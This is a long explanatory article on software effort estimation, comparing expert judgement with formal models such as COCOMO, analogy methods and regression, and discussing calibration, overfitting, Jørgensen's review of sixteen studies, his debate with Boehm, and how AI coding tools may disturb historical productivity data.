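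The two nearest neighbours are the gym and the library, and their average is 125 hours. Weighting each project by 1 divided by its distance, so that the nearer one counts for more, raises the estimate to 135 hours. Adding the online shop as a third neighbour, with equal weights, gives 153 hours.

The calculation is mechanical, but somebody has to decide which features to record, how much each one matters and how many neighbours to use. Researchers have tried to automate some of these choices. In *Enhancing Analogy-Based Software Effort Estimation with Firefly Algorithm Optimization*, Chintada and Cheera (2025) keep only features whose correlation with effort is at least 0.5, then use a search procedure to find the feature weights that give the best estimates on past projects.

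Tree methods also average past projects, but they group the projects using yes-or-no questions. For the five projects above, a program might find that "more than 42 function points?" best separates high-effort projects from low-effort ones. The clinic's website would fall in the same group as the gym, the library and the newsletter tool, whose average is 112 hours. With more data, the program would split each group again.

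One or two unusual projects can change a single tree completely. A random forest reduces this problem by building many trees, each from a different random sample of the past projects, and averaging their estimates. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) used forests of 150 trees, alongside a regression on logarithms and an analogy method with three neighbours. Neural networks and language models can also produce an estimate, with far more adjustable parameters.

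A plain average of past projects can't exceed the largest effort on record. In this example, a system with 200 function points would get an estimate of at most 220 hours. COCOMO or a regression would give a larger estimate, but nobody could be sure that the relationship between size and effort still held for a system that large.

### Whose projects the formula comes from

A formula that suits one organisation may be far off for another. The AT&T formula gives 4,777 hours for 381 function points. At the published ratio of 91 lines of COBOL per point, the same system would have about 34,700 lines, for which COCOMO II with average ratings gives 145 person-months, or about 22,000 hours. The two formulas don't count function points or working hours in exactly the same way, but a company that used either one without adjusting it to its own projects could get estimates that are wrong by a large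 factor.

Differences in counting can be large. In *Software Development Effort Estimation*, a published debate between Jørgensen and Boehm, Boehm recalls differences of a factor of three between the data in one evaluation of COCOMO and data that followed COCOMO's own definitions.

The remedy is local calibration, fitting the formula to past projects of the organisation that will use it. Jørgensen distinguishes three levels. At low calibration, a company uses a general formula with its standard adjustments and does no statistical analysis of its own records. Most commercial tools work like this. At medium calibration, the company keeps the general formula but replaces some of the standard adjustments with its own productivity figures. At high calibration, it derives the whole formula from its own past projects or those of similar organisations.

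The COCOMO II manual shows how to recalibrate the formula's constant, 2.94, using eight example projects. One of them took 201 person-months. Without the constant, the formula gives 77.7 for this project, so a constant of 201 divided by 77.7, or 2.59, would have made the estimate exactly right. The other seven projects give constants between 2.3 and 2.9. Averaging the logarithms of all eight constants and converting back gives 2.62. With this new constant, the estimate for a project with 32,000 lines of code and average ratings falls from 133 to 118 person-months. The USC Center for Software Engineering recommends using at least five projects for this calculation, and reports that changing the constant alone made COCOMO II significantly more accurate.

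Jørgensen cites evidence that formulas built from a company's own project history can also improve accuracy. They need more data, though, because the company has to estimate every number in the formula instead of just one.

### Too few projects

Most organisations have few suitable records, and even the public data sets that researchers use are small. Chintada and Cheera list six, with 15, 24, 62, 64, 81 and 499 projects. The one with 62 projects has 27 features. By Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 past cases per feature, 62 projects are enough to fit weights for three or four of the features.

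Fitting too many weights leads to overfitting, where a formula reproduces chance patterns in the past projects that will not recur. A regression of 62 projects' effort on 27 columns of random numbers would appear to explain about 44 percent of the variation on average (27 divided by 61), but it would be useless for predicting the next project's effort. Analogy methods can overfit too, for example when a program tries thousands of sets of feature weights and keeps the one that happens to fit a few dozen projects best.

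Using fewer features reduces the danger. Testing on held-back projects can reveal it, but with so few projects the result can depend heavily on which ones the researcher holds back. In *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (2025), a look back at the 1997 work, Shepperd notes that the original used separate test projects, but says he would now report how much results vary as well as the typical result.

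Boehm's best-known accuracy figures do not come from this kind of test. In the debate with Jørgensen, he reports that Basic COCOMO came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29 percent of the 63 projects, and Intermediate COCOMO for 78 percent. For a project that took 100 person-months, an estimate within that factor is between 77 and 130. Boehm uses the figures to show how much the 15 ratings improve accuracy, and he objects that several supposed tests of COCOMO had no ratings and so could test only the Basic version.

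Boehm used these 63 projects to build COCOMO, so the figures show how well the model describes the data it was built on. Some of the improvement from 29 to 78 percent probably reflects real differences between projects, since capable programmers would be expected to need less time. But 15 extra ratings would have improved the fit to 63 projects even if some of the ratings were worthless, and because the managers influenced the numbers, it is impossible to calculate how much of the gain would carry over to new projects.

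Statistical methods tend to be less accurate when tested on projects they weren't fitted to. Ihsine and Ihsine repeatedly fitted their three methods to 70 percent of a data set, chose the one that did best on those projects, and tested it on the other 30 percent. In the three data sets that had no human estimates, the chosen method's typical error was a factor of 1.5, 1.7 and 2.1. Boehm used different projects, so overfitting may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

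## When both were tried on software projects, which was more accurate?

Experts did slightly better. Jørgensen's 2007 review covered sixteen studies that had tried both approaches on software work. The experts were more accurate on average in ten of them, and the models in six. He writes that most researchers from other fields were surprised that the models hadn't done better than the experts, while most software researchers and practitioners had the opposite reaction and were surprised that the experts' lead was so small. The studies date from 1990 to 2007, so they compare only the models and estimators of that period. The ten-to-six result also depends on how Jørgensen counted, and many of the studies gave one side an unfair advantage.

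Jørgensen started from a database of journal papers on software estimation and added conference papers from a library search that he last ran in February 2006. He found seventeen relevant papers but left out one, by Pengelly, because it did not fully explain where its estimates came from. He sent his summaries of the other sixteen to their authors and heard back about thirteen, with only minor corrections. One author told him of a relevant paper his search had missed, so it may have missed others.

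The review covers a wide range of experts and models. *An Empirical Study of Analogy-based Software Effort Estimation* (Walkerden and Jeffery, 1999) used 25 students as experts. The models range from COCOMO to the rule that a student project will take as long as the same project took last year.

Five of the studies were laboratory experiments, in which people estimated projects that had already finished. Six were field studies, which compared estimates that companies or student teams had made for their own projects. In the other five, the experts' estimates came from real work, but researchers applied the models afterwards.

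### Two experiments that the experts won

Vicinanza, Mukhopadhyay and Prietula (1991), in *Software-Effort Estimation*, asked five managers to estimate the effort that ten finished projects had required. Each manager came from a different company, had at least ten years of experience and was known for accurate estimates. The projects ranged from 39,000 to 450,000 lines of code and had taken between 23 and 1,107 person-months. The managers saw 37 facts about each project, including the final number of lines, and thought aloud as they made their estimates. They had no written requirements and no client to question. The researchers entered the same facts into COCOMO and a function point formula, without calibrating either.

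The most accurate manager had an average error of 32 percent, and the next most accurate had 66 percent. The function point formula came third with 107 percent, ahead of two managers with 141 and 146 percent. COCOMO's error was 758 percent, and the least accurate manager's was 1,107 percent.

The managers' average error was 298 percent and the models' was 433 percent, so this comparison favours the experts. But one manager accounts for most of the managers' error. He was used to military software and was the only one of the five with no experience of similar projects. Without him, the managers' average error would be 96 percent.

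COCOMO accounts for most of the models' error, in large part because its estimates were generally far too high. In *Case-Based Reasoning in Software Effort Estimation*, Vicinanza, Prietula and Mukhopadhyay (1990) fitted a line relating the estimates to the actual effort on the same projects. The line shows that projects typically took less than a sixth of the effort COCOMO predicted. Recalibrating the formula's constant would have removed much of this error.

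The best manager recalled a similar past project and adjusted its effort, while the other four started from a typical productivity rate and adjusted that. The researchers tried to copy the best manager's method in a program called Estor, and Mukhopadhyay, Vicinanza and Prietula (1992) compared the program with the manager in *Examining the Feasibility of a Case-Based Reasoning Model for Software Effort Estimation*. Estor looked for a similar past project and applied rules based on what the manager had said while thinking aloud. One rule added 20 percent if the new project had a large staff and the old one a small staff.

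On five new projects, the manager's average error was 31 percent, compared with 53 percent for Estor, 103 percent for the function point formula and 619 percent for COCOMO. The manager's error was almost the same as on the first ten projects, so the earlier result was probably not luck.

Across all fifteen projects, the manager's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with actual effort and Estor's had 0.97, compared with about 0.82 for COCOMO and 0.74 for the function point formula. Errors of scale don't affect correlation, so recalibration alone would not have made the two formulas as accurate as the manager or Estor. The manager's estimates also had a scale error, but it was much smaller, and they were typically about a quarter too low.

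Unlike most of the formulas that imitated people in Dawes's studies, Estor was less accurate than the person it imitated. The researchers had to build it from what the manager said, and the transcripts contained little about how the manager chose a past project for comparison. Estor therefore sometimes chose a different project from the one the manager chose, and sometimes had no rule for an important difference between the old project and the new one.

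Jørgensen counts this as a second win for experts, but it is weak evidence about experts in general because the researchers had picked this manager for being the most accurate of the five.

### Two studies that the models won

*A controlled experiment to assess the benefits of estimating* (Myrtveit and Stensrud, 1999) reports the largest of the laboratory experiments. In it, 68 software professionals each estimated one project, chosen at random from 48 industrial projects that used packaged software. They saw numerical facts about that project and data on the other 47. A regression and an analogy program used the same 47 projects.

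The professionals' average error was 243 percent, compared with 154 percent for the analogy program and 127 percent for the regression. The senior group averaged 94 percent and the junior group 321 percent. If everyone belonged to one of these groups, about two-thirds were juniors. Only ten of the 68 professionals had estimated this type of project before.

All three average errors are larger than the 100 percent that would result from estimating zero for every project. Only overestimates can have errors that large, so some of the estimates must have been far too high, and a few of these can raise the average sharply even when most estimates are accurate. The experiment therefore shows that the professionals made more or larger overestimates than the models did, but it is weaker evidence of how they compared on a typical project.

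MacDonell and Shepperd (2003), in *Combining techniques to optimize effort predictions in software project management*, avoided this problem by adding up the errors in hours. They used records from the development of a medical records system, including the estimates that the project managers had made at the time. They fitted a regression and an analogy method to 51 tasks and tested them on 26 others, then repeated this with a different division of the tasks:

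| Method | Total error, first test | Total error, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Project managers | 296 hours | 410 hours |
| Analogy | 254 hours | 360 hours |
| Regression | 241 hours | 223 hours |

The managers' estimates were off by about 11 hours per task in the first test and 16 in the second, while the regression's estimates were off by about 9 in both.

This is better evidence for models than Myrtveit and Stensrud's experiment, because the managers were estimating their own company's work and probably had a lot of information that the models didn't include. Jørgensen was surprised that they did so badly, since experts doing similar work elsewhere had been much more accurate. The managers strongly tended to underestimate, and he suggests that their situation may have biased them or that they lacked expertise. Either problem may limit how far the result applies to other companies, but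 a company whose managers have the same problem would still gain from using the regression.

### All sixteen results

Percentages in the table are average percentage errors (MAPE). Where a study tested several models, the table lists each one's error or the range.

| Study | Setting | Sample | Experts | Models | More accurate on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusters and colleagues, 1990 | Laboratory | 14 project leaders, 1 project that took 8 person-months | Mean estimate 28 person-months | Mean estimates 28 and 49 person-months | Experts |
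| Vicinanza and colleagues, 1991 | Laboratory | 5 managers, 10 projects | 32% to 1,107% | 107%, 758% | Experts |
| Heemstra and Kusters, 1991 | Field (questionnaire) | 597 Dutch companies | 50% of large projects had overruns below 10% | 28% of large projects had overruns below 10% | Experts |
| Lederer and Prasad, 2000 | Field (questionnaire) | 112 organisations | More use, more projects with overruns (r = 0.19) | No significant relationship | Models |
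| Bergeron and St-Arnaud, 1992 | Field (questionnaire) | 89 professionals | More use, smaller errors (r = 0.46) | More use, larger errors (r = 0.27) | Experts |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 1992 | Laboratory | 1 manager, 5 projects | 31% | 53%, 103%, 619% | Experts |
| Atkinson and Shepperd, 1994 | Mixed | 21 projects | 39% | 8%, 50%, 68%, 99% | Experts |
| Jørgensen, 1997 | Field | 26 projects | 20% | 10% | Models |
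| Niessink and van Vliet, 1997 | Mixed | 140 software changes | 57% | 40%, 71% | Experts |
| Ohlsson and colleagues, 1998 | Field | 7 student teams, same project | 16% | 19% | Experts |
| Walkerden and Jeffery, 1999 | Laboratory | 25 students, 2 projects each | 56% | 46% to 114% | Experts |
| Myrtveit and Stensrud, 1999 | Laboratory | 68 professionals, 1 project each | 243% | 127%, 154% | Models |
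| Kitchenham and colleagues, 2002 | Mixed | 145 maintenance projects | 25% | 44% | Experts |
| MacDonell and Shepperd, 2003 | Mixed | 26 tasks in each of 2 tests | 296 and 410 hours in total | 223 to 360 hours in total | Models |
| Ribu, 2001, and Anda and colleagues, 2005 | Mixed | 10 projects | 34% | 23% | Models |
| Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2007 | Field | 18 projects | 18% | 7% | Models |

The models were more accurate in two of the first eight studies in the table and in four of the last eight. Jørgensen thought it was too early to call this a trend.

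The overall score does not allow draws, so the students who beat last year's figure, with an error of 16 percent against 19, count as much as the professionals who lost to a regression, with an error of 243 percent against 127. Jørgensen's earlier version of the review, from 2004, did allow draws. He classed five of its fifteen studies as favouring experts, five as favouring models and five as draws. Twelve of the fifteen are also in the later review.

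Two studies were counted as wins for models in one review and for experts in the other. In one of them, Atkinson and Shepperd tested four models, one of which had an error of 8 percent, compared with 39 percent for the experts. Jørgensen counted this study as a win for models in 2004. In 2007 he compared the experts with the average for all four models, 56 percent, and counted it as a win for experts.

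The same happened to Niessink and van Vliet's study. The two errors in the table, 40 and 71 percent, average about 56 percent, slightly lower than the experts' 57 percent. The researchers also tried less accurate ways of calibrating the function point formula, and the experts presumably do better only if the average includes those.

The choice of model to compare with matters a great deal:

| Comparison | Experts ahead | Models ahead |
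|---|---|---|
| Average expert and best model | 1 study | 7 studies |
| Average expert and average model | 10 studies | 6 studies |
| Average expert and worst model | 6 studies | 2 studies |
| Best expert and best model | 2 studies | 0 studies |
| Worst expert and worst model | 0 studies | 2 studies |

None of these comparisons is clearly the right one. A company doesn't use an average of several models or experts, but it can't be sure of picking the best one in advance either. Only two studies, the experiment with five managers and the one with 68 professionals, allow individual experts to be compared with each model. In both, the best expert was more accurate than every model and the worst was less accurate than every model. In the larger experiment each person estimated only one project, so the best individual may have been lucky.

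Past accuracy helps somewhat in choosing an expert. Jørgensen cites a study of twenty experienced professionals in which the correlation between accuracy on earlier and later programming tasks was 0.40. Using earlier errors to pick the more over-optimistic of two people would have been right 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Choosing a model may be harder. MacDonell and Shepperd tried several ways of predicting which of their three methods would do best on a given task, and none worked.

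Counting studies also gives a comparison with five projects the same weight as one with 145. Jørgensen therefore weighted the twelve studies for which he had a MAPE by their number of observations. The average error was 99 percent for experts and 107 percent for models, about the same as the 100 percent error from estimating zero for every project. The averages are this high mostly because of a few laboratory experiments with very large errors. Without the experiment on five managers, the average is 78 percent for both. He concluded that the evidence did not support replacing either experts or models with the other.

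### What happened in the field

The six field studies are closest to normal working conditions. Experts were more accurate in three and models in the other three, and Jørgensen saw no large difference in any of them.

Three of the six studies rely on questionnaires. Heemstra and Kusters compared Dutch companies that used function points with companies that relied more on judgement. Those relying more on judgement were more likely to keep overruns below 10 percent on projects of every size, though those using function points had fewer extreme overruns on very large projects. Bergeron and St-Arnaud asked professionals about their last project of more than 150 person-days. Early in the project, neither approach was related to the size of the error. By the planning stage, greater reliance on expert judgement was associated with smaller errors, and greater reliance on models with larger ones.

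Lederer and Prasad's survey provides very weak support for models. Organisations that used more intuition and guesswork had overruns on a slightly larger share of their projects, but the correlation was only 0.19, which explains less than 4 percent of the variation. Using models had no significant relationship with overruns. Only holding people accountable for the accuracy of their estimates was associated with fewer overruns.

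These surveys can't show that the estimation method caused the difference, because companies that buy and maintain a formal model may also choose, staff and manage their projects differently.

The other three field studies compared estimates for particular projects, but one involved students, who knew how long the same project had taken the year before. The models were more accurate in both of the remaining studies, which covered commercial projects.

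In Jørgensen's own 1997 study, the company's function point estimates had an average error of 10 percent, compared with 20 percent for its expert estimates. But only five of the 26 projects used function points, and for most of those five the company combined the function point estimate with an expert's. Applying the function point method exactly as textbooks described it gave an error of 58 percent, so the accuracy of the company's function point estimates probably depended heavily on expert judgement.

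Grimstad and Jørgensen studied 18 projects, in which the model's average error was 7 percent and the experts' was 18 percent. But the experts had the harder cases, because the company seldom used the model early in a project and never used it when the estimator had no experience of similar work. Among projects where the estimator did have such experience, the experts' error was 10 percent. None of the other field studies adjusted for this kind of difference, so Jørgensen suspects that those studies also understate the experts' accuracy.

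### Unfair advantages on both sides

Some researchers gave their models information that nobody has when a project starts. Atkinson and Shepperd gave theirs the actual size of the finished software, while the experts had estimated from what they knew at the beginning. A real estimator has to guess the size, so the 8 percent error of their best model is not a realistic target. The five managers and the models they were compared with both had the final size, and it is hard to say which side gained more from it.

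Atkinson and Shepperd's models learned from later projects, as Niessink and van Vliet's did. Niessink and van Vliet's software also tried several analogy models and reported only the most accurate.

In four of the five laboratory experiments, experts received a list of numbers instead of requirements and conversations, so they lacked much of the information they would normally use. Some participants also had little expertise. One student in Walkerden and Jeffery's experiment read that a project had taken a team of two 250 person-hours, and concluded that each person would need 500 hours.

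Other problems favoured the experts. Several of the losing models were general formulas that nobody had calibrated to the organisation. Models can also look worse than they are when a company counts hours differently from the people who built the model, a problem that came up in the debate between Jørgensen and Boehm. For example, the company may include time spent on training and personal email when the model's builders left it out.

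As in Niessink and van Vliet's study, the experts' estimates may have influenced how long the work took. Kitchenham and colleagues, whose study has the most projects of any in the mixed group, concluded that this did not happen in theirs.

Few of the studies checked that "estimate" meant the same thing for both sides, so some of the scores may compare different quantities.

In eight of the studies, the people who evaluated the model had also built it, so they may have wanted it to do well. The experts were still more accurate in six of these according to the review's main table, although Jørgensen gives the number as five in the text. He also suggests that researchers may not have published their results when their own models were less accurate than the experts. If so, the published studies would overstate how well models do against experts.

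Experts were more accurate than models in five of the eight studies where the models' users had little or no opportunity to adjust the inputs. In the other studies, users may have adjusted the inputs until the result felt right, which would make those studies comparisons between experts. This may well explain the 1997 result, but it can't explain the overall score.

### Comparisons since 2007

In a more recent comparison, *Evaluation of Context-Aware Language Models and Experts for Effort Estimation*, Alhamed and Storer (2022) got a similar result. Experts and models had similar accuracy, with the experts slightly better. The data covered 4,327 tasks from open-source projects and 282 from a company that made software for the tourism industry and estimated with planning poker. Each task had a written description, an expert's estimate and the actual time. The models predicted effort from the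 words in the description, using either a random forest or BERT, an early language model.

These tasks were tiny compared with the projects in the older studies. The median task took about one hour in the open-source data and four hours at the company. Alhamed and Storer predicted broad categories of effort, much like the cards in planning poker, rather than exact hours. Before the test they removed about 41 percent of the data, including outliers and projects with fewer than 100 tasks. Their result therefore applies to fairly ordinary small tasks and is of little use to a company planning a two-year project.

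Some researchers have combined the two approaches. In *Learning From Mistakes*, Sarro, Moussa and colleagues used machine learning to predict human estimators' errors so that a team could correct them.

In 2026 Ihsine and Ihsine tested three models on the 145 maintenance projects that Kitchenham and colleagues had studied. In all 100 random splits of the projects, the recorded human estimate was the most accurate single source, typically off by a factor of about 1.3. The models used only function points. Because the projects are the same, this confirms the 2002 result but is not independent evidence that experts are more accurate.

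## Why did formulas not win as clearly as in other fields?

Jørgensen offers three explanations. Many of the models were developed elsewhere and did not suit the companies in the studies. The experts often knew things about a project that the models' inputs left out. The relation between software size and development effort may also vary too much, from company to company and year to year, for a formula to capture it. None of the sixteen studies was designed to test these explanations, so most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

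### Formulas from other companies

Models did better, up to a point, the more closely they fit the company, as we would expect if poor fit is the problem. The table groups the results by level of calibration, from general formulas with standard adjustments (low) to models derived entirely from local or very similar projects (high). A study that tested models at two levels appears twice.

| Calibration | Models less accurate than the average expert | Mixed results | Models more accurate |
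|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 studies | 1 study | 1 study |
| Medium | 1 study | 0 studies | 2 studies |
| High | 2 studies | 3 studies | 3 studies |

(The counts follow Jørgensen's descriptions of the individual studies, which disagree with his summary table about a few of them.)

General formulas usually did worse than the experts, while models built from local projects did about as well. Kitchenham's study was counted as "mixed", although its locally fitted formula had an error of 44 percent, against 25 percent for the experts.

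Only one general formula beat expert judgement. It was based on use case points and was tested on ten projects. Jørgensen suggests that it did well because the projects used to develop it happened to resemble those ten. That may be right, but once the result is known, someone defending the calibration theory could explain away almost any counterexample in this way.

Comparisons within a single study are cleaner, because all the models had to estimate the same projects. Three studies included models at different levels:

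| Study | Experts | Highly calibrated models | Less calibrated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 31% | 53% | 103%, 619% |
| Atkinson and Shepperd | 39% | 8%, 50%, 68% | 99% |
| Niessink and van Vliet | 57% | 40% | 71% |

Every highly calibrated model did better than every less calibrated one in the same study. Calibration may not be the only reason, because the highly calibrated models all worked by analogy and the others were formulas. The experts still did better than three of the five highly calibrated models.

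Dawes's random weights beat experts without any fitting, but fit matters much more in software estimation, probably partly because predictions are scored differently. Dawes used correlations, which ignore errors of scale. Software researchers mostly report the error itself, so a formula needs the right constant as well as sensible weights, and the constant is the part that differs most obviously between companies.

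Calibration may also explain why models did better in the later studies, which more often used models fitted to local data, but not why well-fitted models only matched expert judgement.

### What the experts knew

In the four studies where experts had only the information given to the models, the experts' average error was 157 percent. In eight studies where they had more information, it was 36 percent. Jørgensen concludes that contextual information probably improves expert estimates substantially, but notes that the two groups of studies may not be comparable.

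The 157 and 36 percent figures are not very comparable. The 157 percent is a plain average of 31, 56, 243 and 298 percent. The manager who was used to military software accounts for most of the 298, and the junior professionals in Myrtveit and Stensrud's experiment account for most of the 243. Without these people, the average falls to about 69 percent, which is still nearly twice 36 percent. But the four studies behind that average were all laboratory experiments with unfamiliar data, while the other eight used estimates that people had made for real work, often in their own company. Familiarity with the work could produce the same gap.

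The study results fit the explanation even less well. Experts did better than formulas in three of the four studies where both had the same information, and in seven of the twelve where the experts had more. If context were the experts' main advantage, the formulas should have done better when the information was equal.

Those three wins are weak evidence for experts, however. The five managers won only because COCOMO's huge error counted against the models. The second win was by the best of the same five managers. In the third, the best model was more accurate than the students. These results do not suggest that experts combine the same facts better than a good formula does. They are still evidence against context being the whole explanation, because formulas did not gain the clear lead they have in other fields when context was removed.

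Most of the experts in Grove's meta-analysis also had extra information, yet they seldom beat the formulas. Context can therefore explain why software is different only if the extra information is more useful there. That is plausible, since developers differ widely in productivity and an estimator may know who will do the work. But none of the sixteen studies tested this directly by giving the same estimators more context on some projects than on others.

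A model could include more of these facts, but Jørgensen gives three practical reasons why it usually doesn't. Each extra variable makes overfitting more likely when there are few past projects, users have to understand the model, and most facts that could matter on one project make no difference on most others.

### Whether size predicts effort in the same way everywhere

Jørgensen thinks prediction by formula may be harder in software than in medicine, because software teams change their programming languages, tools and working methods every few years, while patients share a biology that changes slowly.

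His main evidence comes from *On the Problem of the Software Cost Function* (Dolado, 2001), which examined twelve data sets on software size and effort. The exponent on size ranged from 0.66 to 1.49. Software ten times as large would take about 4.6 times the effort at the lowest exponent and about 31 times at the highest. A formula from one of these data sets could therefore be badly wrong about large projects in another.

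Jørgensen himself later gave a reason to be careful with these exponents. In *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, he and Kitchenham point out that eight of Dolado's twelve exponents were below 1, which would mean that large projects are more productive than small ones. Most practitioners believe the opposite, and COCOMO's exponents are above 1. Errors in measuring size may explain the low values.

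Two people counting the same program can easily get different totals, for example because they treat reused code differently. Such errors make recorded sizes more spread out than true sizes without spreading out the effort, which flattens the regression line. If random counting errors add a quarter to the variance of ln(size), a true exponent of 1 will be estimated as 0.8. The distortion is worse when projects are similar in size, because the errors are then larger relative to the real differences. Two companies with the same relation between size and effort could therefore get different exponents.

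The result changes greatly when the regression is run backwards, to predict size from effort. In data from a large telecom company, the usual regression of effort on size gave an exponent of 0.52. Regressing size on effort and then solving the equation for effort gave 1.47. A tenfold increase in size roughly triples the effort under the first exponent and multiplies it by about 30 under the second. The data cannot show which exponent is closer to the truth unless there is reason to think that nearly all the error is in one of the two measurements.

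So Dolado's range of exponents does not prove that the true relation varies as much. Omitted variables and unrepresentative samples may also contribute to the range. The cause makes little difference to a company borrowing a formula, though. If its counters make different errors from those at the company that supplied the data, the formula may not transfer even when the underlying relation is the same.

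The sixteen studies contain little evidence on how change over time affects experts and models. None compared the two before and after a change of technology. The finding that judgement copes better in unstable conditions comes from other kinds of forecasting. A developer's memories of past projects can also go out of date, as a model's data can.

### Teams that work towards an estimate

Some of the experts' accuracy may come from teams working to meet the estimates. A team that believes in an estimate may commit to it and adjust the work until the actual hours match, as the project that cut back on testing did. Jørgensen suspects that people feel more committed to a figure that matches their own intuition than to a model's output, though he found no study that had measured the difference.

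A team that adjusts its work to fit an expert's estimate could reverse a comparison between the expert and a formula. Suppose a developer estimates 140 hours for a job that would take 170 if the team didn't know the estimate, and a formula applied afterwards gives 165. At 170 hours, the developer's error would be 18 percent and the formula's 3 percent. But if the team knows the estimate, drops a few refinements and finishes in 145 hours, the developer's error is 3 percent and the formula's is 14 percent.

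Self-fulfilling estimates could have helped the experts in the five studies where researchers applied the models to finished work, but not in the five laboratory experiments, where the projects were over before anyone in the experiment made an estimate. The experts won four of those five experiments, so self-fulfilling estimates don't explain the overall result.

Experts may also look worse than they are, because most models treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. An expert who expects people to use up any spare hours may deliberately avoid high estimates, and so score worse on a measure he wasn't trying to optimise.

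### Harder projects for the experts

Companies don't assign estimation methods at random. In the clearest example, Grimstad and Jørgensen's study, the experts got the harder projects. The gap of 7 against 18 percent narrowed to 7 against 10 percent on projects where the estimator had experience of similar work, and Jørgensen regards 7 and 10 percent as similar.

The difference in tasks therefore accounts for about eight of the eleven percentage points in the original gap. The exact split is uncertain because there were only 18 projects, and the tasks also differed in ways other than experience.

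Selection can also favour the experts. In the company Kitchenham studied, managers could choose among eight estimation methods and often used several, and the projects with only an expert estimate may have been the simplest.

### The debate between Jørgensen and Boehm

In 2009 Jørgensen and Boehm argued in print about what to do with this evidence. Both normally favour using models and experts together, but they took opposite sides for the debate.

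Jørgensen argued that research and process improvement should concentrate on expert judgement. Researchers had worked on models for more than 40 years and published over a thousand studies and experience reports, yet few companies used the results. Experts had outperformed models in ten of sixteen comparisons, typically using simple, unstructured methods. Only 15 percent of the journal papers on estimation had analysed judgement, so there was probably more room to improve it than to improve models, for instance with checklists and structured group discussions.

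Boehm replied that ten out of sixteen was not conclusive, and he had a point, since a fair coin gives at least ten heads in sixteen tosses about 23 percent of the time. He also doubted that the studies represented normal practice. If most companies relied on experts, their results were discouraging, since the Standish Group had found that only about 30 percent of projects delivered within their estimates, and the software consultant Capers Jones had found only four of 50 with estimates within 10 percent of the actual figures. Jørgensen agreed that expert estimates were often poor but was surprised that models had failed to beat them. Boehm's figures can't explain this, because they cover only how badly the estimates turned out and not how a model would have done on the same projects.

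Boehm pointed to counting rules to explain why models had done poorly. Companies differ in how they count hours and lines of code, and some include test programs in the latter, for example. Jørgensen accepted this but drew the opposite lesson. If using a model properly takes so much training and checking, a company with limited resources might do better to spend them on its experts.

Boehm conceded that models require investment, which was the most common barrier to using them in a Chinese survey of 116 organisations, named by 52 percent. But he thought many organisations found the investment worthwhile, and he had asked 16 managers who buy software and 28 professional cost estimators to compare models with human estimates. On a scale where 3 means equally valuable and 5 means the model is worth much more, the managers gave models 4.3 for preparing cost proposals and the estimators gave them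 4.4. For deciding whether to build, buy or outsource, the scores were 2.35 and 2.7, which favoured human estimates. Jørgensen replied that some professionals' preference for models was not evidence of where improvement was most likely. Boehm's results show that the better method may depend on the decision, but they measure opinion rather than accuracy, and his respondents attended a cost estimation forum, so they may well have been fonder of models than most.

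Jørgensen and Boehm also disagreed about cost drivers, the ratings that COCOMO uses in addition to size. Jørgensen argued that the relation between size and effort was unstable. Boehm replied that everyone had known this for years, and that the ratings were meant to explain the variation. He said that even when a model's total was wrong, it was generally fairly accurate about how much each factor raised or lowered the cost. Jørgensen countered that simple models typically do just as well as complicated ones, which are more likely to overfit.

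Jørgensen objected that when judgement supplies a model's most important inputs, errors in that judgement carry over into the estimate. His favourite example was a project leader in serious conflict with his best programmer, which no model he knew of could take into account mechanically. Boehm answered that COCOMO's capability ratings describe the team, including how well its members communicate and cooperate, but somebody still has to judge how much the conflict should change the rating. Boehm also admitted that models never have enough data on exceptional teams, and that their data come disproportionately from better-performing organisations.

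Boehm's other argument for models was that they are useful for sensitivity analysis, which means working out how an estimate changes when an assumption does. Early estimates can be wrong by a factor of two to four, so a company may want to try hundreds of combinations of size, staff and schedule. A model can run them quickly, but experts don't have time to estimate each one. Jørgensen had seen no evidence that such analysis was useful, and he thought it was harder than estimation because the model has to be right about each relationship, not just the total.

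His later work with Kitchenham supports his argument. A formula with an exponent of 0.8 may predict well enough for projects like those it came from, but it also implies that merging two equal projects into one saves 13 percent of the effort. If the true exponent is 1 and counting errors have lowered the estimate, merging saves nothing, and running the formula faster or more often will not correct the error.

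By the end, Boehm agreed that judgement deserved more research and that neither people nor models would ever be perfect estimators. Jørgensen accepted that expert estimates often involve wishful thinking, that the sixteen studies did not prove experts better on average, and that models had some value. Boehm advised keeping every estimate, comparing it with what happened and recalibrating, and planning so that less important features can be dropped if the work runs over. He no longer believed that feedback would make estimates better and better, because software development kept changing too fast.

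### Past projects and AI coding tools

The spread of AI coding tools is now a test of that last claim. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that decided in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. The changes also got larger, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The researchers caution that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity, and that the size of the effect is uncertain because the tools were not assigned at random.

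The choice of output measure matters even more in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Adopting all the main kinds of AI tool raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Lines of code rose to about 17 times their previous level.

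By those figures, lines of code per release rose about thirteenfold. An estimator who put the new line counts into an old formula based on lines would get an estimate that was far too high. Function points should be more reliable because they count what the software does, but the hours per function point may still change. They may fall far more on a project that is mostly new code than on one that is mostly review and testing, so adjusting a single constant may not be enough.

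Experts may not adjust well either. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, the evaluation group METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI on code they knew well, but believed it had made them faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but developers could still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

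No published study appears to have measured how much less accurate estimates based on pre-AI project data have become. *The Ground Is Shifting* (Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu, 2026) lists effort estimation among the subjects researchers should re-examine with data from before and after generative AI, since a commit no longer reliably reflects human work. *ACEM* (2026) proposes a cost model for development with AI agents, arguing that productivity studies leave out the cost of the tools and the effort of writing prompts and checking results.

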